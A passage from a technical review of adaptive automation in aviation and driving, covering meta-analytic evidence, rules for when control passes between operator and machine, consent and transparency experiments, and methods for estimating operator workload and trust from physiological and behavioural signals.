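In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and found that adaptive automation improved all four outcomes that had enough data to average. Johnson reports the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, *g* converts to the chance that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation does better than a randomly chosen person without it. That chance is 50% when there is no effect.

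| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | Chance of doing better with adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider, no figures given | 61% |

These effects are real improvements if the averages are right, but most of the variation between people would remain. On a workload scale where ratings typically differ by 15 points from person to person, an effect of 0.50 is a drop of 7.5 points. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of results that different designs would produce. Johnson planned to report how much the effects varied between studies but gives no figures, so a designer can't tell whether a new system's effect is likely to be close to the average.

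A larger problem with using these numbers to choose between a fixed and a changing level is that the comparison group could have either static automation or no automation. The experiment with unmanned vehicles shows that a large part of the gain over manual control may come from automation of any kind. A designer needs to know the gain over the best static system, which the meta-analysis does not isolate.

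Johnson also counted a system as adaptive whether the system or the user changed the level, so the averages cover both adaptive and adaptable automation. These can have quite different drawbacks. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review, note that adaptable automation gives pilots who are already overtaxed another task, choosing the level. They also classify an autopilot as static even though the pilot can switch it on and off, which many researchers would call adaptable. With definitions this loose, the same system could be in the treatment group of one study and the control group of another.

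The safety result depends on indirect measures, such as situation awareness scores and responses to simulated failures, because accidents are usually too rare to measure in laboratory studies. There is even less evidence about skill. None of the studies measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term, and only two tested whether people could do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static help, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive help. Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills therefore has almost no data to support it, and Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer practise remains unresolved.

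There are also reasons to be cautious about the averages themselves. The three confidence intervals reported as numbers have exactly the same width, which would be a coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, and the references omit two studies that the discussion of workload relies on. It is safer to take the meta-analysis as a sign that adaptive automation often helps than to put 0.35 or 0.50 into a safety calculation.

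### Triggers and transparency

Johnson also compared triggers for changing the level. Triggers based on the operator's state, such as signs of high workload, had the strongest effects, followed by triggers based on events, such as a fault. Triggers based on the operator's performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. The suggested explanation is that operators who have made a small error may feel able to recover, and may resent a computer that takes over at once. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell likewise concluded that an effective performance-based rule may be hard to design for highly complex work.

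This ranking is a reasonable starting hypothesis, but Johnson gives no effect sizes for the three types. State-based triggers, which rank first, are also difficult to use in practice because they need a reliable indicator of the operator's state. Griffiths and colleagues repeated one of their own experiments with more than a hundred students using the same automation, and could not reproduce its findings on how trust and fatigue predicted slow recovery.

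The other feature that Johnson associated with success was transparency, which means showing the operator which mode is active and why it changed. Johnson linked it especially to trust that matched what the automation could do. Tests with professionals partly support this. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, licensed nuclear crews benefited in two simulator experiments that made the automation of individual plant components more visible. A third experiment, on automation that ran whole procedures, did not show the same benefit. A display that explains a single controller may not be enough to explain a system that is working through a long sequence of steps.

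### What a change costs

Changing the level of automation can itself increase workload for a short time. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments, each with forty people, on a NASA simulation that combines several cockpit-like tasks. The computer could take over one of these tasks, keeping a target centred with a joystick. In the third experiment, conditions changed after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Pupil measurements and the participants' own ratings indicated that workload rose around a change and could stay raised for up to 30 seconds, even though the automation reduced workload after that.

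Fifteen of the forty people in that experiment did not immediately notice that the computer was doing the tracking, despite visible cues and training that Rowan had extended after similar errors in the second experiment. Rowan found no drop in performance around the changes. But the software recorded scores only as five-second averages, which could have hidden a brief lapse of the kind that can be serious at motorway speed.

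### A way to decide

A simple calculation combines these considerations. Suppose an operator is busy 20% of the time, and a designer has estimated the average loss per hour at each level of automation, counting errors, effort and the expected loss from automation failures. The numbers below are invented.

| Level | Cost when busy | Cost when quiet | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fixed | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
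| Intermediate, fixed | 6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| High, fixed | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| High when busy, low when quiet | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |

Changing the level saves 0.8 per hour compared with the best fixed level, which is the intermediate one. A designer who compared it only with the low level would expect to save 1.2. If each change costs 0.1, eight changes an hour cancel the saving, and any change at the wrong moment makes the result worse. In general, changing the level is worthwhile only if

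*G* > *n* × *k* + *e*,

where *G* is the saving over the best fixed level if every change were free and perfectly timed, *n* is the number of changes per hour, *k* is the cost of each, and *e* is the hourly cost of changes that come at the wrong time or not at all. Real designers will rarely know these quantities precisely, but they can usually work through the questions in order:

1. Does the best level differ between situations that the system will actually meet? If the same level is best in busy and quiet periods, *G* is zero and the level should stay fixed, however much demand varies. Johnson found the strongest benefits in fast, risky work such as military drone control and aviation, and less to gain in simpler manufacturing tasks where static automation already worked well.
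2. Would a fixed intermediate level capture most of the gain? It often will when demand varies only moderately. If recovery from failure is the main concern, a good first candidate is a level at which the computer gathers and analyses information while the person still chooses the action. This is easier to test than a changing level, and it spares the operator from having to keep track of modes.
3. How long do the busy periods last, compared with the disturbance a change causes? If workload stays raised for 30 seconds after each change, a busy period of one minute has the operator adjusting to the help for half of it, and then adjusting again once it ends. In that case the designer should make changes less frequent, or choose the level before the busy period starts, for instance by phase of flight.
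4. Does the saving survive a test against the best fixed level? The trial should include failures of the automation during busy periods, because this is when a changing level leaves the operator most dependent on it. It should also include a later session without automation, to find out whether the operators can still do the job by hand.

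## Choosing what triggers a change and who may order it

A designer who decides that the level of automation should change must then write the rule that changes it. Inagaki groups these rules by whether the trigger is an event, a measurement of the operator or a prediction from a model. All three kinds can be written as if-then rules, so a computer could carry them out without human approval. Specialists have argued since the 1980s about whether it should.

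### Events, measurements and predictions

A critical-event rule might have the autopilot take over navigation if an engine fails while the pilot is navigating by hand. The designer assumes that the event would overload almost anyone. Such rules are the easiest to build because the system only has to detect the event and needs no theory of the operator. The Royal Australian Air Force draws lessons from a real emergency that an autonomous landing system handled safely after cabin pressurisation failed. Loss of pressure suits this kind of rule because it threatens any crew and a sensor can measure it directly.

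The same event can lead to different degrees of intervention. Under what Inagaki calls emergency logic, the automation acts without approval. Under executive logic, it prepares the action and waits for a person to approve it. The US Navy's Aegis combat system can work either way. In one mode the operator has to press the fire button, and in another the system fires automatically, because an attack may leave no time for anyone to press it.

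The weakness of critical-event rules is that they don't account for the operator's state. An event that overwhelms one pilot may barely trouble another, and a pilot can be overloaded when nothing on the designer's list has happened. The autopilot on Air France 447 in effect followed such a rule when it disconnected because the airspeed readings had become inconsistent. Disconnecting made sense given the autopilot's limits without reliable airspeed, but the rule didn't depend on whether the pilots were ready to take over.

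Measurement rules take account of the operator. In one of Inagaki's examples, the automation returns a task to the operator when the operator's estimated workload falls below a set value. The estimate may come from heart rate, pupil size or performance, and nobody has to predict how the operator will cope. But performance drops only after the operator has begun to struggle, so help triggered by that drop comes late. Sensors can react to brief fluctuations, and some people dislike being monitored all the time. A threshold set for the average operator may also not suit someone with plenty of capacity left or someone already at the limit. Even so, triggers based on the operator's state came first in Johnson's ranking.

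A model-based rule is meant to act earlier. For example, if the tasks due in the next 30 seconds will demand more attention than the pilot has, the computer takes over the radio. The model might be a queue, like the one Rouse's group used, or a description of how tasks interfere with each other. Two tasks that both involve speech usually conflict more than a spoken task and a visual one. Other models compare the operator's actions with scripts for known plans and flag any action that fits none of them. If the model is wrong about a particular person, the computer helps at the wrong moment, and the operator may not know why.

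These examples mainly concern when the machine should help the person. Returning control to the person often depends on whether the machine can detect that it is reaching its limits. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett argues that most autonomous systems cannot do this. The supervisor then has to watch for trouble and step in fast enough to recover, which people do badly.

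### Why one threshold makes the system flicker

The table uses a series of invented workload estimates to compare two rules for when a computer takes over a task from a pilot. Under the first, the computer does the task whenever the estimate is above 70, and the pilot does it otherwise. Under the second, the computer also takes over above 70, but it hands the task back only when the estimate falls below 55.

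| Seconds | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated workload | 66 | 71 | 69 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 | 58 | 54 | 57 |
| One threshold | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | off | off |
| Two thresholds | off | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off |

Over 25 seconds in which the pilot's workload hardly varies, control switches between the pilot and the automation six times with one threshold and twice with two.

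The table leaves out the drop in workload that the help itself causes, which can bring the flicker back. Suppose the task accounts for 20 points of workload. When the estimate reaches 72, the computer takes over and the estimate drops to 52. That is below 55, so the computer returns the task, and the estimate goes back to 72. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds must be larger than the drop. With a lower threshold of 45, the pilot gets the task back only when the workload including that task would be below 65, which is not enough to trigger help again.

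Even a wide gap cannot prevent rapid changes if demand swings sharply, as when a burst of radio calls is followed by silence. A rule therefore also needs a minimum time between changes. Inagaki describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They found that cycles that were too short disrupted performance. Rowan found that workload can stay raised for up to 30 seconds after a change, which also suggests that the minimum for tasks like these should be well above 30 seconds. The drawback is that an operator who becomes overloaded just after a change has to wait for help. The waiting time should not apply in emergencies or to the operator's own order to take control.

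### Who should have the final say?

Charles Billings and David Woods, two leading advocates of human-centred automation, hold that the operator must have final authority over the automation, including over any change in who does what. One good reason is that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and operators who cannot overrule them have to watch them more carefully. The law often supports this view too. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

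Rouse replies that an overloaded operator is too busy to ask for help. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. The argument is strongest when the operator cannot respond at all, and so cannot authorise a change. Dickson worked on the British Ministry of Defence's "Cognitive Cockpit" project, which considered a safety net for pilots of fast jets. If monitoring showed that the pilot was incapacitated, the system could fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered.

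Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that if an accident leaves too little time for anyone to react, it may be unfair to hold the operator responsible just because the operator formally had all the authority. In such cases, the principle of human authority protects neither the operator nor the people the operator could harm.

The dispute is easier to handle if we separate the right to start automation from the right to end it, as Goodrich and Boer (2003) do in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*. A driver both starts and ends cruise control, whereas a collision-avoidance system starts itself. The operator or the machine can also suggest a change instead of forcing it, as the machine does with a warning. Goodrich and Boer would leave ending automation to the operator only if the operator can easily detect its limits. Otherwise,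 the system must make its limits clear and show when it is switching itself off. BlueCruise did not meet this requirement, because drivers had no way of knowing about its limit on braking for stopped cars.

### One or two seconds on the runway

Inagaki thought that qualitative argument could not settle who should have authority, so he calculated the answer for one decision, whether to abort a take-off when an engine fails. The right choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If the engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. If it fails once the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should continue, and then make an emergency landing.

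Pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide whether to stop, and start slowing the aircraft. In an example from Business & Commercial Aviation's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an aircraft that begins to stop two seconds after V1 needs 500 more feet and runs off the end of the runway.

In Inagaki's model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, so the pilot may misjudge the situation. The pilot may also hesitate over whether the alert is genuine. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert under different allocations of authority.

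A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the answer can depend on speed. Suppose that the aircraft is still below V1 and that 20 out of 100 alerts are false. A computer that always obeys the alert makes 20 needless stops. A pilot recognises half the false alerts and continues, but reacts too late to 10 of the 80 genuine failures. The pilot therefore makes 10 needless stops and 10 late ones. In general, the computer should decide if

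*b* × *L* > *a* × *N*,

where *a* is the share of alerts that the pilot rightly overrules, *b* is the share to which the pilot reacts too late, *N* is the cost of a needless stop and *L* is the cost of a late one. Here *a* and *b* are both 10%, so the pilot should decide as long as a late stop costs less than a needless one. That is plausible at low speed, when plenty of runway is left. Just below V1, a late stop can end in a crash, and the computer should decide.

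Inagaki's full analysis found the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Neither a fully automatic system nor one that always leaves the decision to the pilot is best at every speed.

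There is some evidence that pilots misjudge these situations. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* mentions a study in which almost half of all high-speed rejected take-offs were the wrong decision. But that figure covers only rejected take-offs, so it cannot show how often pilots wrongly continued. It also doesn't show that a computer would have done better. A computer that relied on the engine sensor alone would miss other reasons for stopping, such as a fire that had not yet affected thrust. The analysis shows that machine authority can be justified, but a designer would need realistic values for all the probabilities and costs before giving a computer that authority.

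Inagaki's analysis implies that the display has to change if the pilot is to keep authority throughout. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misjudge which applies. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999, *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional one. Even with the improved display, decisions were less accurate than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

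### Warning a driver, braking or blocking the wheel

Inagaki and Sheridan analysed cars in a similar way. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. A computer can prevent an accident only if it recognises the danger, with probability *d*, and notices that the driver is not braking, with probability *c*. If it brakes by itself, the chance of preventing the accident is *d* × *c*. If it only warns, the chance is *d* × *c* × *r*, where *r* is the chance that the driver responds properly to the warning. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, automatic braking prevents 94% of accidents and a warning prevents 66%.

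False alarms are equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically. A false warning annoys the driver and may make the driver distrust the system, while sudden braking on a clear road may cause a collision from behind. Because emergencies are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one situation in 10,000 were an emergency and the computer mistook one in 1,000 safe situations for an emergency, it would brake about ten times without reason for every time it had to. Automatic braking is therefore justified only if it prevents more accidents than warnings do and its false alarms are extremely rare.

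The machine can also stop drivers from doing something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while, from soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but still lets the driver turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents if the machine is right about the danger, but if it is wrong, the driver cannot overrule it and misses a safe chance to change lanes.

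In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. False alarms cannot explain this reluctance, because the experiments assumed that the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want to do. As a compromise, they propose soft protection, in which the machine starts the change of authority and the driver can reverse it.

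### Asking for help takes effort

Experiments that let people switch automation on have given mixed results. Inagaki reviews one by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in which participants managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to automate a separate tracking task. Later experiments by Harris and colleagues gave more support to Rouse. They found that switching by the participants could help less than switching by the computer when workload changed abruptly, and that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to.

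In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both arrangements on students who tracked a moving target, managed fuel and watched for failures at the same time. In the first experiment, scalp electrodes measured brain activity. The software estimated how engaged the student was by dividing the power of the faster beta waves by that of the slower alpha and theta waves. It then switched the tracking task between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. In the second experiment, students pressed a key whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for ten seconds.

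Each experiment had a control group. Every student in it got the same switches at the same times as a partner in the main group, regardless of the student's own brain activity or wishes. The average workload ratings, out of 100, were:

| | Main group | Control group with the same switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switching by brain signal | 58.6 | 63.3 |
| Switching by key press | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Workload was about 20% lower with the brain signal than with the key. The two systems did not differ significantly in performance or situation awareness.

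The control groups suggest that this advantage had little to do with reading the brain. Switches based on a student's own brain signal did not reduce workload significantly more than switches based on someone else's. The one clear benefit of a student's own signal was better situation awareness among students inclined to be complacent about automation. Students who used the key to ask for help had a higher workload than partners who got the same help without asking, and they managed the fuel less well. The effort of deciding when to get help seems to have caused the difference.

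The experiment may exaggerate this drawback. Each key press turned on the automation for only ten seconds, so a student who wanted a minute of help had to press six times. Bailey and colleagues chose ten seconds because that was the average length of an automatic spell in the first experiment, but such spells are very short compared with those in the research on cycling. Most students with the key used the automation only about 7% of the time. Those who used it more tracked less accurately, perhaps because students who were struggling asked for more help. The brain signal and the key were also tested in separate experiments, so differences between the groups of students could have affected the comparison.

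### The US Army's test of consent and explanation

A computer can also detect that the operator needs help and ask for approval before providing it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a moving circle and managing fuel.

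To trigger changes, the researchers used a model that estimates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other, rather than measuring workload from the body. They calculated a workload score for each of the 192 possible combinations of tasks, and the simulator looked up the score during the session. It could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had the script of coming events, which a real cockpit does not. When the score rose above a "red line", the computer selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When the score fell below a separate "green line", it selected a task to return to the operator.

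Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two design choices:

- With voluntary handoffs, the computer coloured a switch red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, the computer made the change, and the aviator could neither order nor refuse one.
- With the transparent display, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the computer's decision rules. With the opaque display, the aviator saw only the switches.

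The automation was deliberately imperfect, with a target score of 80% on three tasks and 85% on tracking.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness and trust, and that the transparent display increased workload. They recommend asking for the pilot's consent by default and hiding the explanation during demanding phases of flight. Their average results strongly support only part of this. In the table, higher performance scores are better.

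| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
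| Prediction of what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The best-supported result is that aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs, averaging 0.84 against 0.64. They also did much better on the radio task. To test their understanding, aviators were asked, among other things, which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A person who operates the switches should find that easier to remember, so the higher score may not show a better grasp of everything else. Even so, not knowing who is in control is one of the main hazards of changing the level of automation, and consent seems to reduce it. However, aviators were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the displays with voluntary handoffs.

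The evidence on trust is weaker, as ratings of trust hardly differed. Only one individual measure showed a significant effect. With voluntary handoffs, aviators spent about half as long looking at the fuel task while the computer was doing it. Vogl and colleagues interpret the shorter looking time as trust, but aviators in the forced condition had good reason to keep watching a task that the computer might hand back at any moment. Less monitoring is also not always an improvement when the automation often makes mistakes.

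Voluntary handoffs had no reliable effect on workload, whereas the key in Bailey's second experiment raised it. Bailey's students had to notice that they needed help and keep asking for it, while the aviators only had to accept or ignore a suggestion. Having authority may therefore add workload mainly because the person must watch for the right moment. A computer can do that watching while the person keeps the final decision. This arrangement is a sensible default when the operator has several seconds to answer, but it would not work for an aircraft about to reach V1.

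### Does explaining the automation help?

The Army's conclusion that transparency raises workload conflicts with the experiments on nuclear crews and with Johnson's meta-analysis, which mostly favoured transparency.

Much of the conflict may come from an error in the Army report. Scores on the workload questionnaire were almost the same for both displays. Transparency had a significant effect of its own on only two workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the transparent display. Prediction was also much better with the transparent display, although the report's summary states that it was better with the opaque one. Only the understanding score was clearly better with the opaque display.

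Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload, then combined all the workload measures using principal components analysis. The resulting components have arbitrary signs, so a higher combined score need not mean a higher workload. That could explain why the overall test came out against transparency when the individual measures did not. The signs in the table of averages could also be wrong. Until the researchers resolve this, designers should not use the study as evidence that explanations overload pilots.

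Transparency could also help in one setting and hurt in another. The Army's panel added work for aviators already doing four simultaneous tasks, because they had another display to look at and settings to adjust. An operator following a slower procedure in a control room has more time to read an explanation. The effect may also depend on what is displayed. "Abort" helps a pilot on the runway more than "Engine failure" does, because the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do. A graph of estimated workload leaves the operator much more to work out. A useful next experiment would compare the Army's full panel with a short message beside the switch, such as "Tracking returns to you in 5 seconds".

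## Estimating the operator's state while the system runs

Outside a scripted simulator like the US Army's, software has to estimate the operator's state from signals. Vogl and colleagues describe this as a loop of monitoring, estimation and adaptation.

To estimate a driver's workload, a system can film the driver's eyes. Software cuts the recording into windows of a few seconds and reduces each window to a few numbers, called features, such as the average pupil width and how quickly the width changes. A model trained on earlier recordings turns the features into an estimate, perhaps an 80% probability that workload is high. If the estimate is above a threshold, the automation takes over a task. Estimating attention or trust takes the same steps with different signals.

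Nobody can measure workload directly, so researchers label each training recording with the difficulty of the task or the person's own rating. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (*REVELIO*, 2025) point out that a model trained on difficulty estimates the demands of the task, not the person's mental state. The two can differ most in overload. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (*Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, 2025) warn that people who can no longer cope may have a low workload even though the task is very demanding. In that case, labels based on difficulty are wrong for the state that designers most want to detect.

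### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | Window in recent studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and pupils | Where the person looks, and mental effort | 3 to 6 seconds | Pupils also react to light, and trackers lose the eye |
| Heart | Effort and stress | 3 to 50 seconds | Large differences between people |
| Brain waves (EEG) | Mental effort | Often under 2 seconds, longer for multitasking | Movement disturbs the recording |
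| Control inputs | How busy the person is with the controls | 50 seconds | Listening and thinking leave little trace |

The length of the window limits how fast a system can react. Software can update a 50-second window every second, but ten seconds after a sudden overload begins, four-fifths of the data in the window is still from before the overload.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification* (Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali, 2026) compared three of these signals in people doing mental arithmetic. EEG was the most informative single signal, followed by the pupils and then the heart, and combining all three generally worked best. Average heart rate rose from 105 beats per minute between problems to 113 during them, but fell slightly in three of the 13 people with usable recordings. At 113 beats per minute, a six-second window contains only about 11 beats, which may be too few to measure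 how the rhythm varies.

The ranking depends on what the researchers want to detect. In *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025), the heart signal identified stress in new people with 83% accuracy, compared with 75% for skin conductance and 69% for breathing. A racing heart may therefore be better evidence of stress than of a mentally demanding task. Brain waves can be ambiguous too. Pušica and colleagues note that slow theta waves usually increase with mental effort but in some settings increase with drowsiness. Automation that took over more work from a drowsy operator could make the drowsiness worse.

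Oppelt and colleagues recorded 83 people in a driving simulator, a memory test and two video games. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high-load moment above a randomly chosen low-load one, where guessing gives 0.5. Eye tracking reached 0.83, facial movements 0.74, and body signals such as heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance 0.62. The best combination reached 0.87.

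Control inputs and the state of the machine may be more useful than physiological signals for estimating an operator's mental workload. Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, studied professional helicopter pilots in a full-flight simulator and had usable data from seven. Their model reached an AUC of 0.84 with all signals. When they tested each kind of signal separately, control inputs and helicopter state each scored about 0.10 higher than physiology. The estimates seemed to get worse during tasks that didn't show up in the flight data.

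This result is encouraging because aircraft already record the pilot's control inputs. But an estimator that relies on them loses its best signal when the autopilot starts flying. It may be able to detect that a pilot needs help, but then have little evidence for deciding when to give the task back.

### Known people, new people and new tasks

Published accuracies are hard to compare because researchers test their models in different ways. The easiest test splits one recording at random, putting some seconds into training and neighbouring seconds into the test. The model can then succeed by recognising the person or the session. Pušica and colleagues reviewed 83 EEG studies and found that 37% used such a split.

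Booth and colleagues' simplest problem was to distinguish rest, easy arithmetic and harder arithmetic, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers in each category) was 64% on people whose data it had trained on and 50% on new people. Shorter, overlapping windows improved the average result for known people but not for new ones.

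The table gives these results beside some of the best that Pušica and colleagues found when they excluded random splits.

| Task | Tested on | Workload levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Known people | 3 | 64% |
| Mental arithmetic | New people | 3 | 50% |
| Memorising letters | New people | 4 | 98% |
| Several cockpit-like tasks | Known people, new session | 4 | 66% |
| Several cockpit-like tasks | New people | 2 | 76% |
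| Air traffic control simulation | New people | 4 | 55% |

The 98% comes from an experiment in which 13 people did one tightly controlled memory task. Operators usually do several things at once, and results are much weaker under those conditions. Some multitasking studies report accuracies above 80%, but their hard condition pushed people towards overload or was far harder than the easy one. In one study that reached 92%, tasks came up 24 times as often in the hard condition as in the easy one. Other studies add a task to the hard condition. If only that condition includes radio calls, a model may score well just by detecting that the person is listening. Movement also affects accuracy. In one study, accuracy on people the model hadn't been trained on was 71% for those running on a treadmill and 57% for those on an exercise bike.

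Estimates may improve when the training labels come from ratings of how demanding the work is rather than from how often tasks occur. One driving-simulator study, in which a professional rated each part of the drive, reached 86% accuracy on new people. Pušica and colleagues found that studies using such ratings generally did better, though few studies met their standards.

Models that use cheaper sensors are still often wrong about people they were not trained on. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) reports average accuracies of 71%, 63% and 50% from wearable sensors on three datasets, with the lowest for cognitive load. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) tested 72 people, each with a model trained on the other 71. Accuracy was 43% using facial movements, 51% using task scores and 53% using the best combination of the two.

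Workload is even harder to estimate on a new task. Bhagat Smith and Adams (2026) conclude in *A survey of machine learning for estimating workload* that standard methods can transfer to new people doing similar tasks, but that no widely accepted method works for unknown tasks. Pušica and colleagues describe a model trained on a memory task and tested in a flight simulator, where its estimates did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight. When Oppelt and colleagues left an application out of training, their classifier failed completely in some cases. A designer should therefore collect training data on the task operators will do, and collect more when the task changes.

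None of these accuracies comes from an aircraft in flight or a car on a public road. Bhagat Smith and Adams warn that movement disturbs EEG, fixed cameras restrict where people can go, and wearable sensors are noisy. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* finds the measures promising in real workplaces, but leaves it to future research to compare how well each distinguishes levels of workload.

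### Tracking a state over time

A classifier that treats each window separately ignores the fact that trust and workload usually change gradually. A dynamic model uses this fact. Its general form is

*x*(*k*+1) = *f*(*x*(*k*), *u*(*k*)) + *w*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *h*(*x*(*k*)) + *v*(*k*).

The hidden state at time step *k* is *x*, *u* is what happens to the person, and *y* is what the system can observe. The first equation gives the next state from the current state and events, and the second links the state to the observation. The terms *w* and *v* stand for everything the model leaves out. At each step, the software predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with the new observation.

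Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a simple model of this kind for Level 3 driving. It tracks trust *T*, perceived risk *R* and workload *W*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust changes every second according to

*T*(*k*+1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*,

where *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Risk and workload follow equations of the same form with their own values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. That makes 12 numbers to estimate for each driver.

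With the invented values *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.006 and *c* = 0.014, trust stays at 0.70 on an open road. In a construction zone, it falls to 0.694 after one second and below 0.60 after 21 seconds. The model predicts that a driver with a trust threshold of 0.60 will then switch the automation off, unless low risk or high workload favours using it. The threshold makes the trust score easier to interpret, since a score of 0.6 for one person may mean the same as 0.8 for another.

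Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulator in which the automation never failed. They could switch it on or off as they liked, and they rated their trust, risk and workload when the car stopped at intersections. Jeevanandam and Jain first fitted each person's model to the whole drive. The models closely matched all three ratings for nine people, and matched use of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13. But for three of those 13, no threshold was ever crossed, so the model predicted that the driver would never switch the automation on or off.

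Prediction was much harder. The researchers re-estimated the model for the seven people it had fitted best, using only the first half of each drive, and tested it on the second half. Its accuracy in predicting whether the automation was in use ranged from 36% to 100%, and was above 80% for four people and below 50% for two. One driver's reported workload had not changed in the first half, so the data contained no information about what would change it later. For another driver, seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving were enough to predict all three later takeovers.

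### Returning a range instead of a number

When predictions are this uncertain, a single estimate of trust can be misleading. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, developed an estimator that returns every state consistent with the model and the observations. It assumes only that errors stay within fixed limits, whereas most earlier estimators assume that errors follow a particular probability distribution, an assumption that takes a lot of data to check.

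The driver in the last example shows how it works. Suppose that only trust affects this driver's use of the automation.

1. Trust is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.70 as the car drives through a construction zone. The equation moves this range to 0.596–0.694.
2. If the model can be wrong by up to 0.01 per second, the range widens to 0.586–0.704.
3. The driver leaves the automation on, which this driver does only when trust is above 0.60. The range shrinks to 0.600–0.704.
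4. The driver reports a trust of 0.70. If reports can be wrong by up to 0.05, true trust is between 0.65 and 0.75, and the overlap is 0.650–0.704.

If the driver had reported 0.50 instead, the ranges would not have overlapped. That would mean some assumption was wrong, and the software would estimate the model again. This warning is an advantage over a method that always returns a plausible number.

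The software sets the error limits from the driver's own data, choosing the smallest limits for which the model's range contains every rating in the first part of the drive. The result is guaranteed only while the driver's later behaviour stays within those limits.

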